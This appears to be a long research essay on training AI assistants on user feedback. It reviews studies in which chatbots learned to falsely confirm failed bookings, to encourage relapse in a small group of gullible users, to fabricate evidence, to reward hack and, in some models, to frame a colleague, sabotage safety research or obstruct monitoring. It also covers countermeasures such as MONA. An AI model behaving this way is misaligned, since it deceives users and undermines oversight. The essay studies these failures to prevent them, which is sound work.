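Suppose a person exchanges 300 messages with an assistant in a month and then reports in a survey that they feel better. The survey contains almost no information about which replies training should make more likely, a difficulty known as the *credit-assignment problem*.

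A company can find out which of two versions of an assistant is better for people much more easily than it can find out which replies made that version better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need about 16/*d*² people in each, where *d* is the size of the difference in standard deviations. If the two versions differ in their effect on wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, about 400 people per version are enough. If a single reply has a tenth of that effect, detecting it takes about 40,000 people per group.

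Anderson and colleagues list three ways to get a usable training signal, from least to most demanding. The first is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone live with uncertainty, or offering sympathy without endorsing their account of events. Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. The second is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, and use its predictions as interim rewards. The third is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out. This avoids having to work out how much each reply contributed, but researchers must wait for the results.

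*MICA* (2026) presents a method for emotional-support chatbots that uses a simulated user and a judge that scores each turn. It splits the value of a reply into its immediate effect on the user's state and its delayed effect on the rest of the conversation. This should help with replies that are uncomfortable now but useful later. But a compliment can also have a delayed effect, because it can make the user more receptive to whatever comes next. If later scores rise as a result, the method credits the compliment, just as it would credit trust that the chatbot had earned by being honest.

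Others may object that following up with people for months invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that the measurements should be voluntary and minimal, and that companies already train on engagement, which affects people's lives without anyone checking how. They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode and can overrule it, though they admit that defaults and labels still steer people. Both answers seem reasonable if people really do choose the mode.

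A harder problem is that companies may not want to offer one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after OpenAI had released a less validating model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Good advice sometimes leaves a person needing the assistant less, and a company with a target like that would count this as a loss.

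### How far ahead to count

Even a company that wants to measure wellbeing perfectly must decide how far into the future the reward should reach. Researchers call this the *horizon*, and they have disagreed about whether a short or a long one is safer. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why both sides have a point.

A longer horizon captures harms that appear later. Clickbait gets more clicks today, but it leaves people disillusioned with the site and less likely to click later. A system rewarded only for today's clicks will choose clickbait, while one rewarded for clicks over a longer period may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

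But a longer horizon also gives a system time to influence people and benefit from it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them. The system loses 100 points for showing the first one, but doing so turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so the system gains 100 points for each one after that. It breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a person's mind changes once and permanently. If the changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could, causing the change always increases the system's total reward over a long enough horizon.

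Ingratiation works the same way, with goodwill in place of Bob's new beliefs. Suppose praise for the warehouse plan puts the manager in a good mood, which is worth 0.1. The warehouse's losses, worth 0.4, appear in the accounts at the end of month six. The larger budget starts just after that and adds 0.25 a month for six months. Flattery raises the chance of getting it by 0.3. These figures break down the totals from the earlier worked example.

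| How far the reward reaches | Mood | Losses | Expected gain from the budget | Flattery compared with candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Six months | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Nine months | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.225 | −0.075 |
| Twelve months | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.45 | +0.15 |

Flattery gets a higher reward than candour when the reward is measured after one day, because the harm hasn't appeared yet. The same is true at twelve months, because the budget has had time to make up for the harm. Candour does better only from the end of month six until the two become equal in month ten. So even the twelve-month reward, the most complete measure of the good the assistant does, favours ingratiation.

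A developer could try to choose a horizon inside that window, but the window may not exist. If the larger budget started after one month, flattery would already have gained 0.375 from it by the time the losses appeared and would still be ahead by 0.075, so no horizon would favour candour. Some kinds of advice also take longer to show results than others, so a horizon that suits warehouse plans may be wrong for hiring decisions.

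Asking people for a verdict at the end doesn't solve this problem, because the assistant may have changed them by then. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does, and in the end she really is satisfied with her unhealthy diet. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation should count, including the person's at the start, at the end and at each moment. Each either rewards some influence people would object to or makes the system so cautious that it can hardly do anything.

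### Rating advice after seeing the result

There is a way to judge advice by its late consequences without waiting for them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, let a simulation supply the consequences before anyone gives a rating. Their method has four steps:

1. A user asks a chatbot for advice.
2. The user makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, for example that the television lacks the 8K resolution the user needed.
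4. A rater who has seen this result judges the conversation, and the chatbot trains on that judgement.

In ordinary training, the rater has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot's words influence that guess, so the chatbot can raise its rating by sounding optimistic. In the simulation, whether the television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about it. The simulator will sometimes be wrong, but as long as it doesn't see the chatbot's answer, the chatbot can't bias the errors in its favour.

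The experiments used a simulated shop where the chatbot could see each product's features and the customer could not. Language models played both the customers and the raters. When a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of purchases fell, until customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to falsely claim that products met customers' requirements. When a chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and value rose.

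Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people. Value is −1 if the customer buys a product that fails their requirement, 0 if they buy nothing and 1 if they buy the cheapest suitable product. Satisfaction is rated out of 5.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
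| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that asking users to rate an assistant at the end of a chat can be misleading. People were about equally happy with both chatbots, though one had mostly led them to purchases they regretted. Training on hindsight ratings helped much less on a separate test of sycophancy. The sycophancy rate was 68.5% before either kind of training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings, and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings.

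Hindsight ratings also ease the trade-off in choosing a horizon, because they separate how far ahead the rater looks from how long the system has to benefit. For the warehouse plan, the simulation could cover only a year of sales and staff costs. The rater would see the losses and mark down the flattering review. The simulation would leave out the assistant's budget, so winning a larger one would bring the assistant no reward. A careless developer could easily undo this by simulating the whole company for that year, including the five hundred employees whom the better-funded assistant went on to help.

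The shop was an easy case because a list of features determined whether each purchase was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events will need better simulations. A language model can identify whether a television has 8K resolution much more reliably than it can predict whether a marriage will be happier next year. For business plans, a company can at least test the simulator on old plans whose results it knows, and use hindsight ratings only for the kinds of advice where the predictions are accurate.

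## What systems learn when feedback can be gamed

Feedback is *gameable* if a system can improve it in ways that don't help the person giving it, or that harm them. In a mild example, Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions learned to say needless goodbyes. Researchers can study much worse examples in simulations, where they can reward a chatbot for harmful advice without harming anyone.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They repeated a simple loop:

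1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulated users rate its replies.
3. The best-rated conversations count as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated as a thumbs-down, and training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

The conversations began from about 128,000 invented situations in four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
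|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs again | Support for the idea | Encourage it, sometimes with advice on how |
| Booking: the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Keeping quiet about the error | Say that the booking had worked, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user going ahead, which the simulation made a pleasant experience | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
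| Politics: the user asks about a divisive topic | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

Before this training, the model behaved well in the therapy and booking settings. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because their method relies on random variation between replies and doesn't search for clever strategies. Small differences in the ratings were enough to push the model far from its safety training.

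The chatbots in the table used two of Jones's tactics. The therapy and politics chatbots agreed with the user, and the booking chatbot presented its own work favourably. The booking case is more worrying for companies because it doesn't depend on the user having a weakness. Customers can't see a failed tool call that the chatbot doesn't mention, so even a sensible customer gives a good rating to a false confirmation. Similarly, an assistant could tell the manager that it had checked the staff costs in the warehouse plan when it hadn't.

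### Singling out two users in a hundred

Most people discussing an addiction with a chatbot would probably not reward it for encouraging a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users. The gameable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rated such encouragement highly. The others came across as independent and preferred sound advice.

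Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. To see why, suppose gameable users rate encouragement 1 and sound advice 0, and everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice then gets an average rating of 0.98, encouraging everyone gets 0.02, and giving each user the answer they prefer gets 1. Training therefore favours targeting the gameable users, but a developer who watches average ratings will see only a small rise, from 0.98 to 1, and may well take it for an improvement.

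The result held even when the researchers removed any mention of gullibility from the user descriptions, so other differences between the two groups were enough for the chatbot to distinguish them. In a real product, the cues could come from earlier conversations or a memory of the user's habits. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to single out because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

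An assistant that flattered managers to benefit from their budgets would need the same ability to distinguish between types of users, and a job title is a much clearer cue than gullibility. But in this experiment, the chatbot could use the cues only to predict how a user would rate it, because the simulated users had nothing else to give.

### Why tests and safeguards missed it

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Many of the models scored about the same as before training, even when every user in training had been gameable. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original model.

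The tests failed because their questions didn't resemble the conversations in which the model had learned to misbehave. Security researchers use the term *backdoor* for a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here training on ratings produced one unintentionally. A company can look for such behaviour in conversations like those it trained on, but an outside tester who doesn't have them may never supply the right cue. Finding a rare target also takes many conversations.

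The researchers then tried two safeguards. In the first, they added public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers to the training data. This didn't reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting by much, even when the added data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

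The second safeguard was a filter in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked. Instead, the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The filter was bad at recognising this as harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the obvious cases, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the remaining borderline ones.

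Reading a model's reasoning is of limited help. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy model on a mix of users, 10% of whom were gameable, then asked it to write down its thoughts before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, although training had never rewarded written reasoning. The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about the model's motives. It is stronger evidence that reviewers shouldn't be reassured when a model gives a kind reason for its behavior.

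### Does it hold for other models and real people?

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is old and small by current standards, and its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models. The largest of these has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes it about three times the size of the Llama model but still far smaller than the systems companies now sell.

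The closest follow-up gives only modest support. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also simulated therapy conversations in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, using a slightly newer Llama model. They varied the share of "biased" users, who were inclined towards harmful choices. They then trained the model on the conversations that users rated highest and measured deception on a separate test.

| Share of biased users in training | Deception rate | Sycophancy rate |
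|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.9% | 14.0% |
| 0% | 27.9% | 23.3% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 27.9% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 27.9% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 37.2% |

With 10% biased users, deception was only 2.6 percentage points higher than with none, and it was lower again at 20%, which is weak support for the paper's emphasis on how few biased users it takes. The rise at 50% and above is more convincing. Sycophancy rose by nine points even without biased users, which suggests that training on ordinary satisfaction also contributes. However, a second training method, which also used the worst-rated conversations, produced no steady rise in sycophancy. Because Hu and colleagues measured honesty on general questions, their results can't show whether the model had learned to single out biased users. The evidence for targeting still comes mainly from the original simulations.

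Other researchers have trained models on audience reactions other than a thumbs-up. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write two competing messages, such as sales pitches or social media posts, for 20 simulated readers, then trained them on the message that most readers preferred. Harmful content usually increased, though from a low level, even though the models were told to stay truthful. With one of the training methods, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, which the paper reports as a 57% increase. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, but in Llama's it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

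El and Zou also checked one result with real people. Participants compared product descriptions by a trained Llama model with those by the original, and chose the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. So a model can learn from simulated customers how to please real ones. The check doesn't show that the misrepresentation won people over, since very few of the descriptions contained any.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect when they rewarded only a change of mind. Using records of old criminal trials in London, they trained a small Qwen model to act as a prosecutor and rewarded it for making a juror, played by another model, more confident of guilt. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims the prosecutor made up. When the juror started out sceptical,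 training raised the number of made-up claims from about one per case to more than six. After training, nearly every case argued to a sceptical juror contained a fabrication, compared with 73% of cases argued to a neutral one.

The fabrication spread to tasks outside the training, in which a seller tried to get a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advised a patient. Not all of it was deliberate. Wei and colleagues found that, as training went on, the models became worse at judging whether their own invented claims were true. A reward can therefore teach a system to mislead people without the system keeping track of the truth, which is another reason not to rely on asking a model whether it has been honest.

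Safeguards worked better for Wei and colleagues than for Williams and colleagues, although none removed the problem completely. The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable ways to persuade, a few honest examples and a penalty for misleading tactics. Training the model to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself. The penalty may have worked better than the earlier filter because the judge could compare each claim with the list of evidence.

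Feedback from real users can also be gamed. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes Meta's work on chatbots in everyday use, reports that models trained to predict users' thumbs-up were too easy to exploit as a direct reward. Like hearts, many of these reactions come at the end of a conversation, among the thanks and good wishes, so the models came to favour flattery. They also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. After a failed experiment, the team used the models' predictions only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies. The GPT-4o update is further evidence that real feedback can be gamed, though neither case involved anything as extreme as the simulated therapy chatbot.

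Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of models from five families to find the training stage at which models start dropping a stated answer when the user objects, a form of sycophancy. The behavior was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, and present in every model that had gone through later training. That later training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preference ratings, so the result doesn't show that ratings alone cause the behavior.

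### From one exploited reward to others

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way that the developers didn't intend. Examples include flattering a rater and writing a program that stops before its tests can run, so that no test fails. A developer might tolerate a little flattery on its own, but a model that learns one such trick might become more likely to try others, perhaps including *reward tampering*, which means changing the process that calculates the reward.

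Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour carried over to related situations, and often from one of their four settings to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacking learned in a small test environment also appeared in unfamiliar kinds of task. In both studies, the exploits stayed fairly similar as they spread.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether models would progress from sycophancy to tampering with their reward. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the study trained models on a series of tasks, and some did progress to tampering, but only in very rare cases. This is the most direct evidence that pleasing people can lead to something worse, though the researchers had designed the tasks to encourage that progression.

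More recent studies mostly start with models that cheat at programming. Taylor and colleagues' *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) trained models on demonstrations of reward hacking in harmless tasks, and the models then misbehaved in other ways. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*. Anthropic then reported the same effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). The company gave models information about possible hacks, either in their instructions or in invented documents, and trained them on programming tasks like those it uses for its products. Models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

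Outsiders couldn't check this directly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models. As a control, they ran the same training with the hacks disabled. The models learned to cheat in most conditions, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. For some of the runs in which models learned to cheat, the table gives the average over six tests of misbehaviour and the rate on the "frame colleague" test, in which a model can falsely incriminate a co-worker. Much of the Olmo models' misbehaviour occurred on that test. GPT-OSS 20B did worse on a test of whether it would obstruct a new monitoring system, with rates of 18% and 14%.

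| Model | How it learned about the hacks | Average over all tests | "Frame colleague" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 4.0–4.3% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 10.0–12.8% | 39–65% |
| Olmo 7B | Both | 10.1–14.8% | 44–71% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 5.7–6.3% | 15–25% |
| Olmo 32B | Both | 5.6% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% |
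| GPT-OSS 20B | Both | 2.3% | 0% |

The rows for instructions alone come from the most misaligned runs, so a typical run would show less misbehaviour. In the largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, misbehaviour fell after training with both sources. The Olmo 7B control drifted towards misbehaviour without any hacking, and in two of the four models the invented documents alone increased misbehaviour before the programming tasks began. Some of the high rates in the table may therefore have little to do with learning to cheat.

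*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a clearer positive result with a larger Llama model. Jose and Stastny gave the model 103 programming problems with faulty tests, so cheating was the way to pass. It learned to cheat almost every time, and as it began to cheat, it also misbehaved more in other situations. Copies trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed did not misbehave more, so the programming practice wasn't the cause.

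The same study tested two ways to stop cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheats, but it doesn't learn to treat cheating as a sign that it should misbehave generally. This worked for Jose and Stastny, as it had for Anthropic, but Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in their models. Jose and Stastny also tried first training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described hacking favourably when asked, but its stated opinions poorly predicted the effect of later training. After it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents.

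Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence on reward hacking as "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. They found two studies that agreed, but the rates of the worst behaviour were low and the findings had not been confirmed in natural conditions. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and Jose and Stastny's controlled result has since strengthened the case. It is now fairly clear that learning to exploit one reward can lead to other misbehaviour in some models, but how often this happens in ordinary training is still unclear.

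### Pleasing people to gain resources

A model that learns one exploit can go on to use others without aiming for a bigger budget. Its behavior would be instrumental ingratiation only if it pleased someone because of what that person could give it. None of these experiments trained a model in a setting where a person it pleased could give it anything beyond a good rating.

The advice setting in Williams and colleagues' study partly resembles instrumental ingratiation. The chatbot's first reply influences what the user does, the simulation makes the result pleasant, and the user then rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot therefore gains later reward by changing something in the world, as the assistant would by winning a budget. But it persuades the user to act rather than making itself liked, and the only benefit is a higher rating one turn later. When Williams and colleagues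 tried conversations of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with one or two steps, but training was unstable, so this is weak evidence about what better methods would produce.

In the "frame colleague" test, a model can gain influence by inventing a rule violation by a human manager. The model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that the board will expand the AI trading programme if one more manager is caught breaking the rules. Some of the Olmo models framed the manager in more than half of the trials, which is alarming even in a made-up scenario. However, they did this by harming a colleague, not by flattering anyone. To find out whether the expansion was the reason, researchers would have to run the same scenario with the board's decision already final and see whether the model still framed the manager.

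*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a community of 25 AI agents, all running on GPT-4o, that needed resources to survive and could work, attack each other or give each other gifts. The study used instructions to make the agents care more or less about particular values. Sycophancy was more common when the agents put more emphasis on benevolence, with a correlation of 0.79, which suggests that a prosocial goal may not prevent flattery. But instructions rather than rewards shaped the agents' behaviour, and benevolent agents might simply be nicer to everyone.

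A more direct experiment could adapt Williams and colleagues' loop. Simulated managers would review the assistant's plans without rating them. After each review, they would decide how much computing time one copy of the assistant gets for its next tasks, granting more when pleased, while a second copy would get a random amount. Both copies would be rewarded only for how well they did those tasks. If only the first copy learned to flatter, it must have done so because flattery earned it more computing time. Adding interns with no say over computing time would then show whether it had also learned whom to flatter.

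## Writing the objective so that being liked earns nothing extra

When the manager with the warehouse plan also controls the assistant's budget, flattery earns the assistant more reward than candour if

*γ*(*p*F − *p*C)*V* > *b*C − *b*F.

The left side is what the system gains from flattery through the budget, and the right side is what it loses by giving worse advice. A developer can try to change any of the four quantities.

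| Quantity | In the example | Candour wins if it is | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on later benefit, *γ* | 1 | below 0.67 | Give credit for less of the future |
| Extra chance of a grant from flattery, *p*F − *p*C | 0.3 | below 0.2 | Let someone else decide, or ignore this route in the reward |
| Value of the budget, *V* | 1.5 | below 1 | Charge for the budget |
| Benefit lost by flattering, *b*C − *b*F | 0.3 | above 0.45 | Reward accuracy and candour |

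Because the inequality multiplies the first three quantities, modest changes to all of them can be enough. With a weight of 0.85, a difference of 0.25 and a budget worth 1.3, the left side falls to about 0.28, below 0.3, although none of these changes would be enough alone.

*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that training on approval gradually makes agreeableness one of a model's own objectives, so the remedy has to be in the training objective rather than in better instructions. Telling the assistant not to flatter would be simpler, but if the reward still favours flattery, further training will also favour versions of the assistant that ignore the instruction.

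### Giving credit for less of the future

If the reward gives later benefit a weight of 0.6, candour earns 0.98 and flattery earns 0.95. This weighting works only if bad advice does its harm straight away. In the month-by-month version, the warehouse's losses appear after six months and the larger budget starts just after that, so a discount shrinks both. No constant monthly discount makes candour win, because one steep enough to make the budget unimportant also makes the losses unimportant, leaving only the manager's good mood to affect the reward.

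Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to ignore later events without ignoring later harm. The name stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. Training looks only one step ahead, but an overseer judges each step by its likely long-term effects:

1. The assistant takes a step, such as writing its review of the warehouse plan.
2. An overseer estimates how useful the step will be in the long run, without seeing what actually comes of it.
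3. Training makes steps with high estimates more likely.
4. If the manager grants a larger budget a month later, training gives the review no credit for it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action that maximises

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*₀ is the reward for the present step and the other terms are rewards for later steps. MONA replaces all the later terms with the overseer's approval, *A*, so the system learns to maximise *r*₀ + *A*. The assistant can still learn to give advice that pays off in a year, provided the overseer can see why it would.

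Farquhar and colleagues used the same kind of causal diagram as Everitt and colleagues to prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control the approval, for instance by misleading the overseer about what a step will achieve.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. The researchers first told the model to program badly so that training would have room to improve it. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate high-quality tests.

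The loan experiment is closer to flattery. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It summarised a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher doubtfully, then relied on that difference in its decision. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions. Ordinary training can therefore teach a model to choose its tone in one step for its effect on the next, and a monitor that checks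 for particular content can miss this.

The third setting was a simple grid world where a program had to push one box into a hole. A program that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box to score twice, but did not do so when trained with MONA. Adding errors to the overseer's estimates made the MONA program less reliable at the task, but there was usually still a planning distance at which it did well without cheating.

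MONA would remove the assistant's reason to flatter the manager to secure next month's budget, but only if the overseer ignores the budget when estimating how good each action is. An overseer who thinks "the manager will like this, and then we can support five hundred more people" would approve flattery for the same reason that a wellbeing reward encourages it. MONA also doesn't help with ordinary sycophancy, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because a flattering reply earns approval within a single step. The manager should therefore not be the overseer.

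Steps also need to be short enough that no grant falls inside one. If a developer treats a week of unsupervised work as one step, and the manager grants a budget on Wednesday, the reward at the end of the week may depend partly on what the assistant did with the money.

### What MONA costs when wellbeing is the goal

MONA's main drawback for a wellbeing reward is that it can't use real outcomes. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer with a frozen copy of the model that made the decision, and used the result of that decision as the approval. The model went back to encoding nationality. A survey that asks people how they are doing six months after receiving advice also measures a result of the system's actions. If the developer feeds the answers back into the reward, the system will be rewarded for anything that improved them, including a budget won by flattery.

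The developer has to rely instead on an overseer's prediction of what will be good for someone, and that prediction may be poor on matters like marriage or grief. A partial solution is to choose and train overseers using outcomes from the records of human advisers, since the assistant can't have influenced those outcomes.

In hindsight ratings, raters judge advice after seeing a simulated result. Farquhar and colleagues object to this method because simulated outcomes can also reward multi-step schemes, but they accept that a system gains nothing from exploiting things the simulator leaves out. A simulation that leaves out the assistant's budget should therefore be safe against this problem, though an overseer's prediction would be safer in general.

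The other drawback is that a system learns only strategies that the overseer can recognise as good. When the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, expert players thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would have trained it not to play the move. An adviser probably loses less from this than a Go program, since people have to understand advice to act on it sensibly. In early 2025 the researchers thought that AI systems were still too weak to need MONA, and recommended closer monitoring first. Agents now do much longer tasks, so the case for trying MONA on assistants that can gain budgets or permissions is stronger.

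### Letting someone else decide on grants

A finance committee that never sees the review reduces *p*F − *p*C to zero. But real committees often ask the manager's opinion. Suppose the committee follows the manager's recommendation half the time and otherwise grants the budget with a probability of 0.3. Flattery then gives the assistant a 0.4 chance of the budget and candour gives it 0.25. The difference of 0.15 is too small to make flattery worthwhile, but flattery becomes worthwhile again if the committee follows the manager more than two thirds of the time.

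A company could also keep the manager's opinion out by having the assistant make its requests on a separate form. The committee would see what the money is for, what it should achieve, and audited figures on earlier work, but not conversations or satisfaction scores.

A fixed budget is simpler still. If every team's assistant gets the same computing time for the year, none can get more by flattery, but an excellent assistant gets no more than a poor one. Companies accept a similar loss with human employees. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argue that because supervisors would otherwise favour people they like, firms tie pay less closely to performance and allocate rewards by bureaucratic procedure, even though the procedures sometimes give the wrong result.

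If the manager must still decide who gets the reward, the company can change the manager's own incentives. *Ingratiation*, the quiz experiment with students in Lyon, includes a version in which the student who awarded the points earned more when the three contestants answered more questions correctly. Leaving out ties, the best performer won 84% of the awards, up from 68%. But agreeing with the student who awarded the points still helped, and contestants changed their opinions about as often as before. They may have expected agreement to matter more than it did, since they never learned who had won the other awards or why.

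Giving the student in charge a more accurate measure of ability made little difference. It made more difference when the student knew that contestants could change their opinions. Having the closest opinion then raised a contestant's chance of the award by 10 percentage points, compared with 22 points when contestants couldn't change their opinions. If a warning reduced the effect of the assistant's flattery in the same proportion, *p*F − *p*C would fall from 0.3 to about 0.13 and candour would be the better strategy. That assumption is optimistic for AI systems, because warnings and labels did not protect the shoppers who used a persuasive chatbot.

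Users should decide for themselves how much time, attention and private information to give an AI system. No third party should decide, for example, whether someone stays on a companion app for another half hour. The developer therefore has to leave these decisions with the user and change the system's reward instead.

### Giving no credit for effects through goodwill

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a reward that ignores what a system achieves by a route its designers specify. They call something *delicate* if it is hard to say how we want it to be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are one example, and a manager's goodwill towards an assistant is arguably another.

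In their example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. A robot that maximises its reward pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific objective scores each plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path, because the objective lets it respond to changes it had no incentive to cause.

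To apply this to the assistant, a developer would score every review as if the manager's goodwill were what it would have been after a candid review. The chance of a larger budget is then 0.2 in both cases:

- Candid review: 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.10
- Flattering review: 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.80

Candour scores 0.3 higher, which is the full difference in the quality of the advice. Unlike a short horizon, this objective still counts the later benefits of good advice. It can also allow honest persuasion. A review might lead to a budget because the manager likes the assistant or because the manager has correctly concluded that it is useful, and the developer can reward only the second. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intentionally bring about an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its reward. This objective has no such path through goodwill, so an assistant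 that had learned the best policy under it would not intend to win goodwill.

The developer also has to define what the manager's goodwill "would have been". The most principled choice is to simulate how the manager would react to a trusted policy, here an assistant that always reviews candidly. It is simpler to assume that goodwill changes in some typical way, or to hold it at its level before the conversation. The estimate must not depend on what the assistant actually did, or the incentive to win goodwill returns.

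The greatest difficulty is knowing all the routes by which being liked can lead to a grant. Perhaps the committee reads a satisfaction score that nobody mentioned to the developer, or managers recommend their favourite assistant to colleagues who have their own budgets. In the example, a few missed routes do no harm as long as together they raise the chance of a grant by less than 0.2. If they raise it by 0.25, flattery gains 0.375 through them and is again the higher-scoring choice. The inventory of resources and grantors helps only with the routes that someone thought to write down.

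Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out other difficulties. A developer has to observe the delicate thing at least partly, which is hard when it is a feeling. Experiments alone can't measure the effect of a single route over several steps, so the method needs a simulation or further assumptions. Removing an incentive also doesn't stop side effects. In their simulation of an article recommender, the new objective slowed the change in users' tastes without noticeably reducing accuracy, but tastes still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

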